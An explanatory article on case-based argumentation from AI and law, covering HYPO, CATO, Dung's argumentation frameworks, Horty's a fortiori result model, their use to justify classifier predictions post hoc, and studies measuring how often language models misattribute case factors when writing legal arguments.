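# Justifying a classifier's outcome by arguing from precedents: dialogue games modelled on legal reasoning

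## Training examples as precedents, and argument as a game

Case-based argumentation justifies a decision by comparing it with earlier decisions on similar facts, as lawyers do when they argue from precedent. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have built programs and formal models of it since the late 1980s. Some of them now apply those models to classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples how to sort cases into categories. The training examples serve as the decided court cases, and the classifier's output on a new case is treated as the ruling that one side wants.

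Suppose that a telephone company wants to know which customers will cancel their subscriptions, and that a classifier predicts of one man that he will stay. Someone asks why. One possible defence is to point to a past customer who resembled him and who did stay. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, produced such a defence from a public data set of about 7,000 telephone customers. The new customer and the past one differ on six points:

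| The new customer, compared with the past one | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| has been a member for three months less | less likely to stay |
| has total costs that are $21 lower | less likely to stay |
| is a man, where the past customer is a woman | more likely to stay |
| shares the membership with a partner, as she did not | more likely to stay |
| pays $7 a month less | more likely to stay |
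| pays by automatic bank transfer, where she mailed a cheque | more likely to stay |

An opponent of the prediction would point to the first two rows. The man has been a member for a shorter time and has spent less, and customers like that leave more often, so her loyalty is weak evidence that he will stay. A defender would answer with the other four rows. In Prakken and Ratsma's system, the outcome "stay" follows if his advantages make up for his weaknesses. The two customer records don't show whether they do, so the user has to judge.

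### Classifiers and justifications after the fact

A binary classifier takes a case, described by its values for a fixed list of features, and returns one of two outcomes: stay or leave, admit or refuse, edible or poisonous. In supervised learning, an algorithm derives the rules that lead from features to outcome from training data, a table in which each row describes one past case and is labelled with its outcome. The telephone table has 7,032 rows and 21 features, among them the monthly charge and the method of payment. Its label records whether the customer cancelled, as 27 per cent did. After training, the classifier can predict the outcome for a row that has no label.

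People affected by a classifier's prediction often cannot find out what produced it. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2025), in *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge*, give two reasons why a classifier may be a "black box". First, it may be too complex to read. A neural network, for example, typically predicts better than a decision tree, which is a readable chain of simple tests, but is much more opaque. Second, a company may own the classifier and keep its workings secret. Prakken and Ratsma point out that access to a secret model is impossible and that access to an opaque one is uninformative.

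Their method therefore justifies a prediction after the classifier has made it ("post hoc") and without inspecting the model's internals ("model-agnostic"). It requires the list of features, the ability to observe the classifier's output for a given input, the labelled training data, and knowledge of which way each feature pushes the outcome. *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2023) evaluates a variant that doesn't need the labelled data, because it takes its past cases from the classifier's own earlier predictions.

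Because the method needs so little information, it cannot show how the classifier reached its output. The woman who stayed may have had almost no influence on the prediction about the man. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that their method shows how a different, more interpretable model can justify the prediction, and that this justification can differ completely from the way the classifier works. The method also reverses the usual order of the legal programs, which start with the facts of a new case and work towards an outcome. It starts with the outcome and then searches for precedents to support it, roughly as an advocate does when her client has already told her what to argue for.

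In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2026) describe the theory of precedent as a way to analyse how machine learning systems use their training data, or how they should use it. Justifying an outcome after the fact mainly helps with the second question, because it doesn't involve observing how the system actually used the data.

### Factors, dimensions and cases

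Arguing from a past case requires knowing which of its differences from the new case matter and which outcome each one favours. In research on AI and law, a *factor* is a fact that is present or absent and favours one of two outcomes. Sharing the membership with a partner, for example, favours staying. In disputes over trade secrets, the subject of the early legal programs, a defendant's bribery of the plaintiff's employee favours the plaintiff, and the plaintiff's own disclosure of the secret to outsiders favours the defendant. Whoever decides the case has to weigh each factor against those on the other side, whereas the condition of a legal rule would ordinarily decide the case by itself.

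A *dimension* is a feature with several values, ordered by how strongly they favour one outcome over the other. Length of membership is a dimension. It makes little sense to ask whether twenty months speak for staying or for leaving, but twenty months speak for staying more strongly than ten do, and less strongly than thirty. Formally, a dimension is a triple

d = (V, ≤ₒ, ≤ₒ′),

where V is the set of values and each of the two outcomes, o and o′, has its own ordering of them. The orderings are mirror images: v ≤ₒ v′ holds exactly when v′ ≤ₒ′ v holds, so whatever makes a case stronger for staying makes it weaker for leaving. A factor is then a dimension with only the values 0 and 1. The values need not be numbers. One dimension in trade secrets law ranks the plaintiff's security measures, from minimal measures, through controlled access to the premises and restricted entry for visitors, up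 to restrictions on where employees may go. Each step favours the plaintiff more than the one before.

The *tendency* of a factor or dimension is the direction in which it pushes the outcome. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026), in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*, imagine officials who use a classifier to label violent incidents as terrorism or not. In their example, more casualties push the outcome towards "terrorism", while a more sophisticated weapon pushes it away because such weapons point to organised crime. One could not guess the weapon's tendency from the feature alone, so it has to come from an expert or a calculation.

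Prakken and Ratsma calculated the tendencies in the telephone data from correlations. For each numerical or yes-or-no feature, they computed the Pearson correlation with the outcome, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, and used its sign to determine the tendency. For a feature with several categories, such as payment method, they computed a correlation for each category and ranked the categories by the result. The method doesn't require a theory of why a bank transfer counts as better than a mailed cheque, or being a man as better than being a woman.

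The model's simplicity limits what it can express. It treats every dimension as independent of the others, so it cannot represent the overlap between the first two rows of the table, which probably record much the same fact because total costs grow with the length of membership. It also cannot express a feature whose low and high values both favour the same outcome. Prakken and Ratsma give the example of blood pressure, where low and high values both suggest disease and a normal value suggests health.

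A *case* consists of a fact situation, which gives a value for every dimension, and an outcome. A past case is a *precedent*, and the *case base is* the collection of precedents that both sides may cite. The *focus case* is the new case whose predicted outcome needs defending. In the telephone example, the labelled table is the case base, the woman who stayed is a precedent, and the man is the focus case. If he had been at least as strong a candidate for staying as she was on every dimension, her outcome would have carried over to him a fortiori ("all the more so"), with nothing to argue about. It doesn't carry over this way because his membership is shorter and his total costs are lower.

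### Arguments and attacks

The defence of the prediction now consists of a claim, an objection and an answer to the objection. Deciding whether the claim survives requires a general account of when an argument withstands attack. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gives the standard one. It defines an *abstract argumentation framework* as a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a relation that specifies which arguments attack which. The framework is abstract because it leaves out the arguments' content. One can draw the arguments as points and the attacks as arrows, and whether an argument survives depends only on the arrows.

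Dung's own illustration has three arguments. Two people, I and A, whose countries are at war, quarrel over who is blocking negotiations.

- i₁: My government cannot negotiate with yours, because yours does not recognise mine.
- a: Your government does not recognise mine either.
- i₂: But your government is a terrorist government.

Person I puts forward i₁ and i₂, and person A puts forward a. The arguments i₁ and a attack each other, since each puts the blame on the other side. The argument i₂ attacks a, because i₂ offers an excuse for withholding recognition, and no argument attacks i₂.

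Which of these should a cautious listener accept? Dung says that an argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if S contains a counterattack against every one of its attackers. Write F(S) for the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to S. The cautious listener starts with nothing, accepts whatever needs no defence, then accepts whatever those arguments defend, and goes on until nothing new comes in:

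- F(∅) = {i₂}, because i₂ has no attackers.
- F({i₂}) = {i₁, i₂}, because the only attacker of i₁ is a, and i₂ attacks a.
- F({i₁, i₂}) = {i₁, i₂}, so the process stops.

The resulting set is the *grounded extension*, the least fixed point of F. Every framework has exactly one. Here it contains both of I's arguments and leaves out *a*.

Without i₂, the arguments i₁ and a would attack each other and have no other attackers, so F(∅) would be empty and the listener would accept neither. An attacked argument belongs to the grounded extension only if another argument defends it, so its own counterattack is not enough. *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Modgil and Caminada, 2009) accordingly describes the grounded extension as placing the highest burden of proof on the arguments it admits.

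### The two-player game

Someone who questions a single prediction has no use for a list of every acceptable argument. They want to know whether one argument holds up, and what holds it up. A game between a proponent and an opponent provides both. The proponent opens with the argument under test, and after that the players take turns, one argument at a time. *Strong admissibility revisited*, a study of such games, gives the standard rules:

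1. Each move by the opponent must attack the proponent's last move.
2. Each later move by the proponent must attack the opponent's last move.
3. The proponent may not use the same argument twice in one discussion. The opponent may.

A player who has no legal move loses. Prakken and Ratsma also require the proponent's reply to attack the opponent's argument without being open to attack by it in return. This restriction does not disadvantage the proponent. As Modgil and Caminada explain, if the proponent answered an argument x with an argument y that x also attacks, the opponent could play x again, and the proponent could not repeat y.

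In the quarrel over negotiations, if the proponent opens with i₁, the opponent's only possible move is a. The proponent cannot repeat i₁ but can play i₂, and the opponent then loses because nothing attacks i₂. If the proponent opens with a instead, the opponent can play i₂ and win at once. Without i₂ in the framework, a proponent who opens with i₁ would lose, because the only argument that attacks a would be i₁ itself, which cannot be repeated.

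The proponent may win one discussion only because the opponent chose badly, so an argument passes the test only if the proponent has a *winning strategy*, a plan of replies that succeeds whatever the opponent does. The strategy forms a tree with the tested argument at the root. Each of the proponent's moves is followed by every argument that attacks it, and each of the opponent's moves is followed by one reply. Every branch ends with a move by the proponent. An argument belongs to the grounded extension if and only if it has a winning strategy, so the tree proves that the argument belongs. Systems that justify classifiers show this tree to the user.

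The tree for the telephone customer could have two branches. The proponent opens by citing the woman who stayed. In the first branch, the opponent can object that the man has the shorter membership and the lower total costs, and the proponent replies that his lower monthly charge and his other advantages compensate for that. In the second, the opponent can cite a similar customer who left, and the proponent replies that, with the compensation granted, no relevant difference remains between the woman's case and the man's. Citing the woman again would not help, because two precedents with opposite outcomes can attack each other, as i₁ and a do. Both branches end with the proponent's move, so the opening citation is in the grounded extension.

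That result depends heavily on which attacks the framework contains. If the opponent could add that a discount of $7 a month does not keep people who joined recently, and the proponent had no answer, the first branch would end with the opponent's move and the same citation would fail. Prakken and Ratsma's framework contains no such attack, and it does not allow the opponent to reply once the proponent has claimed compensation.

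## HYPO and CATO: a lawyer's moves written as a program

The attacks in such a framework come from legal practice. A lawyer whose opponent cites a precedent usually points to facts that distinguish it from the current case or finds another case that was decided the other way. HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and her student Kevin Ashley developed at Amherst in the 1980s, generated both kinds of reply for disputes in US trade secrets law. In a typical dispute, a company (the plaintiff) claims that a competitor or a former employee (the defendant) wrongly took information that the company had kept secret. There are usually facts on both sides. For example, the company may have locked its laboratory but described the product to a customer.

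*A formalisation of argumentation schemes for case-based reasoning in ASPIC+* (Prakken, Wyner and colleagues, 2013) traces a line of programs that began with HYPO. Ashley and his student Vincent Aleven later built CATO in Pittsburgh, which gave the lawyer better ways to argue about whether a difference between cases matters.

### Cite, answer, rebut

HYPO described a case by its dimensions. One of them was competitive advantage, the time or money the defendant saved by having access to the plaintiff's information. A greater saving made the plaintiff's case stronger.

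The program ranked precedents by what they had in common with the new case. One precedent is more *on point* than another if it shares every dimension that the other shares with the new case, and at least one more. Bench-Capon points out in *Some Observations on Modelling Case Based Reasoning With Formal Argument Models* that HYPO ignored amounts at this stage, so a competitive advantage was either present or absent. HYPO used the amounts later, when it distinguished cases or varied their facts to find where the outcome might change.

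The argument has three steps. The plaintiff cites a precedent, the defendant distinguishes it and cites a counterexample, and the plaintiff distinguishes the counterexample. Three made-up cases from *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (Zhang and Ashley, 2025) illustrate these steps. They use CATO's yes-or-no factors, which are easier to follow than graded dimensions.

| Fact | Favours | New case | Precedent the plaintiff won | Precedent the defendant won |
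|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff took security measures | plaintiff | yes | yes | yes |
| The employee now being sued developed the product alone | defendant | yes | yes | yes |
| Competitors knew the information | defendant | yes | yes | no |
| The defendant reverse-engineered the information | defendant | yes | no | yes |
| The plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations | defendant | yes | no | no |
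| The plaintiff's disclosures to outsiders were confidential | plaintiff | no | yes | no |
| The defendant used restricted materials | plaintiff | no | yes | no |
| The information concerns customers and suppliers | defendant | no | yes | no |
| The plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders | defendant | no | no | yes |
| Reverse engineering could reveal the information | defendant | no | no | yes |

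Each precedent shares three facts with the new case. Two of those facts are the same for both precedents, but the third differs, so neither precedent is more on point, and each side has a case to cite.

1. The plaintiff cites the precedent that the plaintiff won. That company had also taken security measures, and it won even though the employee had developed the product alone and competitors knew the information.
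2. The defendant distinguishes that precedent. The earlier company had placed its outside disclosures under confidentiality, and the earlier defendant had used restricted materials, neither of which is true now. The new plaintiff also gave the information away in negotiations, and the new defendant obtained it by reverse engineering. The defendant then cites the other precedent as a counterexample, because it too involved security measures, a sole developer and reverse engineering, and the defendant won.
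3. The plaintiff distinguishes the counterexample. The company that lost had disclosed its information to outsiders, and reverse engineering could reveal that information.

The last point in the rebuttal is worthless. If the new defendant did reverse-engineer the information, reverse engineering could reveal it in the new case too. The table has "no" in that cell only because whoever or whatever composed the case left the factor off the list. A program that compares lists would still make the point, because it doesn't represent how one factor affects another.

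### CATO's hierarchy

CATO describes cases by 26 factors, 13 for each side, numbered F1 to F27 with no F9. Bench-Capon notes that factors don't record amounts, so CATO, unlike HYPO, cannot generate the argument that the defendant in one case saved far more time than the defendant in another.

CATO added knowledge of what the factors are evidence for. Aleven arranged them in a hierarchy, with concrete factors at the bottom and more abstract ones above. For example, whether the information is a trade secret depends on three abstract factors: whether the plaintiff made efforts to keep it secret, whether it was known or available to others, and whether it was valuable. Each of these has concrete factors below it, often for both sides. Security measures are evidence that the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, while disclosure in negotiations is evidence against this.

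A lawyer can use the hierarchy to *downplay* a difference between two cases, by finding an abstract factor on which they are still alike, or to *emphasise* it, by finding one on which they differ. Aleven built CATO to teach law students these moves. Another of Ashley's students, Stefanie Brüninghaus, worked on IBP, a later program that tried to predict who would win instead of only setting out the arguments.

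### Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery

Tony Mason, a bartender, invented a cocktail called Lynchburg Lemonade from Jack Daniel's whiskey, Triple Sec, sweet and sour mix and 7-Up. The drink was popular, and he talked to a sales representative of the distillery about using it in a promotion. About a year later the distillery was preparing a national campaign for the drink, but Mason received nothing. He sued, claiming that he had disclosed the recipe because he was assured that his band would appear in the promotion.

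M. Bryce and Associates v. Gladstone is a possible precedent. Bryce sold a method for designing information systems and presented it to the defendants, hoping they would buy it. The defendants then produced a manual that duplicated the method's procedures, forms and standards, and Bryce won the case.

Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Towards Formalising Argumentation about Legal Cases*, use CATO's analysis of the two cases, with a simplified hierarchy:

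| Factor | Favours | Mason | Bryce | Abstract factor above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations | defendant | yes | yes | efforts to maintain secrecy |
| F4: defendant agreed not to disclose it | plaintiff | no | yes | efforts to maintain secrecy; notice of confidentiality |
| F6: plaintiff took security measures | plaintiff | yes | yes | efforts to maintain secrecy |
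| F15: plaintiff was the only maker of the product | plaintiff | yes | no | information known or available |
| F16: reverse engineering could reveal the information | defendant | yes | no | information known or available |
| F18: defendant's product was identical | plaintiff | no | yes | none listed |
| F21: defendant knew the information was confidential | plaintiff | yes | yes | notice of confidentiality |

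If Mason's lawyer cites Bryce, the argument can run as follows.

1. **Mason cites Bryce.** Both plaintiffs disclosed their information in negotiations (F1), but both had taken security measures (F6) and both defendants knew that the information was confidential (F21). In Bryce, F6 and F21 outweighed F1, so they should do so again.
2. **The distillery distinguishes on F16.** People could work out the recipe from the drink, and the defendants in Bryce had no such point in their favour.
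3. **Mason downplays by cancellation.** He was the only one making the drink (F15). F15 and F16 bear on the same abstract factor, whether the information was known or available, and they pull in opposite directions. F15 therefore cancels F16.
4. **The distillery distinguishes on F4.** The defendants in Bryce had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the distillery had not.
5. **Mason downplays by substitution.** The agreement mattered as evidence of the plaintiff's efforts to maintain secrecy. Mason's security measures are evidence of the same thing, so F6 can stand in for F4.
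6. **The distillery distinguishes on F18.** The product in Bryce was identical to the plaintiff's, and CATO's description of Mason contains no such factor.

The distillery attacks Mason's argument at two points. F16 is a reason for the defendant that the court in Bryce did not have to weigh, so even if the shared factors favoured the plaintiff there, they may not outweigh F16 in Mason's case. F4 and F18 cast doubt on whether the shared factors decided Bryce, since the plaintiff may have won only because of the agreement or the identical product. The distillery could also have challenged the same inference with a counterexample, a case in which F1, F6 and F21 were present and the defendant won.

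Mason has no answer to the sixth move. The simplified hierarchy places nothing above F18, so he can neither substitute another factor for it nor cancel it. Under Dung's account of acceptability, one unanswered attack makes his argument unacceptable. The real jury did find for Mason, but it awarded him only a dollar. The argument's failure shows that, with these factors and this hierarchy, Bryce alone isn't enough to justify a decision for him. Another precedent or a more detailed hierarchy might have been enough.

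Mason's two successful replies depend on the hierarchy just as much. Step 5 treats a signed promise by the defendant and the plaintiff's own precautions as two ways of doing the same thing, and a judge could well reject that equivalence. Prakken and colleagues keep Aleven's hierarchy fixed, but they acknowledge that someone could build a different one, and that the parties could then dispute which abstract factor a given factor belongs under.

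### One difference, emphasised and downplayed

The distillery need not accept step 5. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, give a fuller version of CATO's hierarchy, in which the existence of an express confidentiality agreement is a separate abstract concern. Bryce had such an agreement and Mason had nothing comparable. The same hierarchy therefore lets the distillery emphasise F4 by describing it as a contract and lets Mason downplay it by describing it as a precaution, and both descriptions are accurate.

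Zhang and colleagues give exact rules to settle such clashes. Suppose the plaintiff won the precedent, and the precedent contains a factor for the plaintiff that the new case lacks. The defendant can emphasise this difference if, for some abstract concern above the missing factor, the new case has no other factor that supports the plaintiff. The plaintiff can downplay the difference if, for some abstract concern above the missing factor, the new case does have another factor that supports the plaintiff. Links in the hierarchy are either strong or weak, and support through a weak link is ignored if an opposing factor in the same case has a strong path to the same concern. A difference is *significant* if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it.

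In one example of the rules, a company sues a former employee over trade secrets. The company had no security measures and had waived confidentiality, but the employee knew that the information was confidential. In the precedent, a company without security measures had lost. The company in the new case distinguishes the precedent by pointing to the employee's knowledge (F21), which supports the abstract concern that the defendant had notice of confidentiality. Nothing in the precedent supported that concern, so the difference is significant.

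The rules favour the side that wants to downplay a difference. A factor often falls under several abstract concerns, and if the cases are alike on just one of them, the difference is insignificant, however much the cases differ on the others. In one test case, a language model analysed a precedent in which the plaintiff had disclosed the information in a public forum (F27), which helped the defendant to win. The model found that one could both emphasise and downplay the absence of this factor from the new case, because the new plaintiff had disclosed the information in negotiations. The rules therefore made F27 insignificant, although a lawyer might still consider public disclosure worse than disclosure to one negotiating partner.

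### What neither program decides

HYPO and CATO produce arguments for both sides and leave the user to choose between them. In *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, Bench-Capon and Sartor observe that programs like HYPO identify differences between cases but don't justify accepting or rejecting their importance. CATO also emphasises and downplays these differences, but the user must still decide whether its arguments are persuasive.

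In 1998 Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor turned exchanges of this kind into a formal dialogue game. Their key step was to represent a precedent as rules, which Bench-Capon explains with letters in place of real factors. Let A, B and C favour the plaintiff, and D and E the defendant. A precedent that contains A, B, D and E, and that the defendant won, becomes three rules:

- R₁: A ∧ B → plaintiff wins
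- R₂: D ∧ E → defendant wins
- R₃: R₁ < R₂

R₁ gives the strongest reason available to the plaintiff and R₂ the strongest available to the defendant. R₃ records the court's decision that R₂ takes priority. The players use conflicting rules like R₁ and R₂, and priorities like R₃, to argue about a new case, so it is always clear what each argument attacks.

HYPO's three steps fit this form. Suppose the plaintiff won one precedent, which contained A, B, C, D and E. The defendant won another, which contained A, D and E. A new case contains A, B, D and E.

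The plaintiff cites the first precedent, whose rule for the plaintiff requires A, B and C. The current case lacks C, so the plaintiff *broadens* the rule by dropping that condition. The defendant distinguishes the first precedent because C is absent and cites the second precedent as a counterexample. The plaintiff distinguishes the second precedent because it lacked B, which is present in the current case.

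At this point there are no more precedents to cite, and those already cited don't establish whether losing C matters more than having B. Bench-Capon concludes that neither the older programs nor the formal game can settle this. A rule about the burden of proof could end the dispute by making one side lose unless it establishes its claim, but that rule must come from outside the case base. In some other cases, the recorded priorities settle the outcome, because the new case is at least as strong for one side as a precedent that side won.

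In HYPO and CATO, even this comparison of strength assumes that an extra factor for one side always strengthens that side's case. Prakken and Sartor treat this as a default with exceptions. In their example, two factors that each favour one side when taken alone favour the other side when combined.

Bench-Capon and Sartor look for the missing preferences in the purposes of the law, using three old cases about wild animals. In Pierson v. Post, the plaintiff was hunting a fox on open land when the defendant killed it and carried it off, and the defendant won. In Keeble v. Hickeringill, the plaintiff lured ducks to his own pond for a living, the defendant scared them away out of malice, and the plaintiff won. They treat the third, Young v. Hitchens, as the new case. In it, one commercial fisherman was closing his nets when another sped into the gap and caught the fish.

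The first fisherman, the plaintiff, can cite Keeble because he too was earning his living. His rival can reply that the plaintiff was not on his own land and that both men were earning a living. A HYPO-style program could list these points without ranking them. Bench-Capon and Sartor therefore link each factor to a social value it serves. Protecting a person's livelihood promotes productivity, whichever side that person is on. Requiring a hunter to possess the animal keeps the law clear and so discourages lawsuits. In Young, a decision for the plaintiff would promote productivity, while a decision for the defendant would promote productivity and also discourage lawsuits. That additional value gives a reason to decide for the defendant, as the court did.

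That reason is only as good as the list of values and the assignment of factors to them. Neither can be inferred from the three decisions alone, so someone has to supply and defend them. A lawyer can do so by appealing to the purpose of a legal rule, but a table of telephone customers has no comparable purpose that would explain why a cheaper monthly plan should make up for a short membership.

### Language models as advocates

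Ashley himself now calls programs built on hand-coded legal knowledge "passé". In *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation* (Ashley, 2026), he argues that their argument templates are still useful as instructions for large language models, which can write the arguments in prose. But a language model can make up facts about a case, whereas HYPO could cite only the facts in its case descriptions.

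*Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, by Zhang, Gray and colleagues, measured how often this happens. In May 2025 the researchers gave eight language models the three-step template and the factor lists of a new case and two precedents, with about twelve factors per case. They generated 30 such sets of three cases for each test. Another model, GPT-4.1, then extracted the factors that each argument attributed to each case, and the researchers compared them with the lists.

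In the ordinary test, the new case shared factors with both precedents. In the hardest test it shared none with either, and the prompt instructed the models to stop if they found no common factors. The table gives false attributions as a percentage of the factors in the three cases.

| Model | False attributions, ordinary test | Real factors used, ordinary test | False attributions, nothing shared | Stopped when nothing was shared |
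|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4% | 85% | 0.8% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.0% | 54% | 5.7% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.1% | 42% | 11.6% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.6% | 69% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.6% | 78% | 8.5% | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.6% | 65% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | 8.3% | 61% | 9.9% | 57% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 8.6% | 73% | 11.1% | 23% |

With about 36 real factors in each set of cases, DeepSeek's error rate of 8.6 per cent means roughly three false attributions per argument, and GPT-4o's 0.4 per cent means about one in every eight arguments. The measure favours models that cite few factors, because it divides the errors by all the factors in the cases rather than by those the model cited. GPT-4o-mini used only 42 per cent of the real factors, so its error rate of 3.1 per cent means that about 7 per cent of the factors it cited were false. For Qwen, that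 share is about 12 per cent.

The errors the researchers describe in the ordinary test are mix-ups, in which a model assigns a factor from one case in the set to another. That can do more damage than a wild invention. In Zhang and Ashley's experiment, Llama 4 Maverick argued the dispute from the start of this section, over the sole developer and the reverse engineering. In the plaintiff's rebuttal, it attributed restricted disclosures and restricted materials to the new case. Those were facts of the plaintiff's precedent, and their absence from the new case gave the defendant two of its best objections, which the false statement removed.

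That experiment tested four models on 90 sets of cases for each of three situations, with about five factors per case. When the cases shared relevant factors, a single model with a standard prompt made false attributions equal to 0.4 to 1.6 per cent of the real factors. When they shared none, the figure rose to between 6 and 22 per cent, and the models almost never stopped. GPT-4o never stopped, even with a longer prompt that told it to abstain from arguments it could not ground, though it had stopped 87 per cent of the time in the other study. The two studies used different prompts and case sizes, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

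Zhang and Ashley also added a reviewer, a second instance of the model that checked each draft against the factor lists and could tell the writer to stop. With the reviewer and a third instance that polished the wording, false attributions in the cases with nothing in common fell to between 2 and 8 per cent. The share of those cases in which the models stopped now ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-4o to 88 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. Ordinary code could make the same check without error, because the cases were already lists of factors.

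Citing the right factors is also easier than judging which differences matter. Zhang and colleagues tested this judgement by applying their rules for emphasising and downplaying differences to 253 pairs of cases with four factors each. Five reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found all the differences every time. They correctly judged whether a particular difference could be emphasised or downplayed 65 to 92 per cent of the time. Only 11 to 34 per cent of their answers were completely correct when they had to list every significant difference.

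One missing or superfluous factor made the whole answer wrong, but this strict scoring does not seem to explain the drop. GPT-5 judged single differences correctly 92 per cent of the time. If its errors were independent, that rate would give complete lists that were right about half the time even with eight differences, the most that two such cases can have. Only 23 per cent of its lists were right. These models have since been superseded, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current ones.

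Zhang and Ashley (October 2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, tested whether CATO's factors can be detected in a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They had a model write about 7,900 short passages, most of them built around a single factor, fed them to three small open models, and trained simple classifiers to detect each factor from the activations. The classifiers detected all 26 factors almost perfectly in all three models. But a classifier that saw only the words and word pairs in the passages did nearly as well, so the result doesn't show whether the models represent the legal concept or only the wording. The experiment also didn't test whether the models use this information when they write an argument.

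## Horty's a fortiori rule, and whether real data obey it

Under the a fortiori rule, a case at least as strong for one side as a precedent that side won must also be decided for that side. The philosopher John Horty formalised this rule in his *result model* of precedent, which first covered factors and, from 2019, also dimensions. Prakken and Ratsma's method for justifying classifier outcomes is based on the result model, so its justifications are most useful where the training data follow the rule.

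### The result model

A decision shows that the factors on the winning side outweighed those on the losing side. It doesn't show how much any factor weighs. Still, extra factors for the winner, or fewer for the loser, can only make the balance clearer. Let F and G be fact situations, each a set of factors, and let o be one outcome and o′ the other. F is *at least as strong* as G for o, written G ≤ₒ F, if

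- every factor in G that favours o is also in F, and
- every factor in F that favours o′ is also in G.

If G is the fact situation of a precedent with outcome o, and G ≤ₒ F, then the precedent *forces* outcome o for F. One such precedent is enough, however many others the case base contains.

A *relevant difference* is either a factor for o that only the precedent has or a factor for o′ that only the new case has. A precedent forces its outcome on the new case exactly when there are no relevant differences between them.

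A case base is *consistent* if no precedent in it forces the opposite of the outcome another precedent received. If F is at least as strong as G for the plaintiff, then G is at least as strong as F for the defendant. So if the plaintiff won G but lost F, each decision contradicts the other.

*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) uses two small trade secrets precedents, c1 and c2. The table lists them with a new case, F1.

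| Factor | Favours | c1 (plaintiff won) | c2 (defendant won) | F1 (undecided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant deceived the plaintiff | plaintiff | yes | no | no |
| The defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee | plaintiff | no | yes | yes |
| The plaintiff took security measures | plaintiff | yes | no | yes |
| The information is obtainable elsewhere | defendant | yes | yes | no |
| The product is reverse-engineerable | defendant | no | no | yes |
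| The plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | defendant | yes | yes | yes |

The plaintiff in F1 wants to rely on c1, but two relevant differences prevent c1 from forcing a win. The plaintiff in c1 had been deceived and the plaintiff in F1 had not, and the product in F1 is reverse-engineerable, which favours the defendant. The bribe in F1 is not an obstacle, because it makes the plaintiff's case stronger than in c1. The information in c1 was obtainable elsewhere, but this is not an obstacle either, since the plaintiff won in spite of it.

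The defendant wants to rely on c2, which also differs from F1 in two relevant ways. The information in c2 was obtainable elsewhere, which helped the defendant in that case, and the plaintiff in F1 took security measures, which the plaintiff in c2 had not. Neither precedent forces its outcome, so a court could decide F1 either way without contradicting c1 or c2. Choosing between them requires further argument, and Prakken and Ratsma's game starts at this point.

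By contrast, c1 forces a decision for the plaintiff in a case with only three factors: deception, security measures and information obtainable elsewhere. That case has both of the factors that helped the plaintiff in c1, and no factor favouring the defendant that c1 lacked.

Horty's other model, the *reason model*, also records the court's reason, a set of factors for the winner that the court found sufficient to outweigh all the loser's factors. Suppose the court in c1 relied on the deception alone. A later plaintiff who was deceived but took no security measures can then rely on c1, provided the defendant has no factors beyond the two in c1. The result model doesn't allow this, because the security measures may have been necessary for the plaintiff to win c1. Van Woerkom and colleagues show that the reason model is equivalent to the result model after removing from each precedent any of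 the winner's factors that are not in the court's reason. Training data doesn't include reasons, so research on classifiers mostly uses the result model.

### A case base as a classifier

Six factors allow 2⁶ = 64 fact situations. Precedent c1 forces a win for the plaintiff in the eight that include deception and security measures but not reverse engineering. Precedent c2 forces a win for the defendant in the four that include disclosure and information obtainable elsewhere but neither deception nor security measures. In the other 52, including F1, the precedents permit either outcome.

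The two precedents therefore define a function from fact situations to three values, which Liu and colleagues write as 1 for the plaintiff, 0 for the defendant and ? for undetermined. This makes the case base a classifier, but one that leaves 81 per cent of the situations undetermined. If the courts had given deception as their reason in c1 and disclosure in c2, the same precedents would settle 24 situations instead of 12.

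Liu and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, about classifiers that return one of the three values for every possible fact situation and never withdraw an outcome when the case for it gets stronger. A case base is consistent if and only if some such classifier agrees with all of its precedents. A single policy obeying the a fortiori rule could therefore have produced all the decisions in a consistent case base, though it need not have.

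According to van Woerkom and colleagues, the Dutch national police have built the model into a system that helps people identify fraudulent web shops.

### When precedents force opposite outcomes

Real courts contradict one another. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example with three trade secrets cases.

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
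|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | security measures | reverse-engineerable, disclosed | plaintiff |
| Case 2 | security measures, deceived | reverse-engineerable | defendant |
| Case 3 | security measures, deceived | reverse-engineerable, disclosed | undecided |

The plaintiff in Case 2 lost, although she had more in her favour and less against her than the plaintiff in Case 1, who won. Case 3 is at least as strong for the plaintiff as Case 1 and at least as strong for the defendant as Case 2, so the two precedents force opposite outcomes in Case 3.

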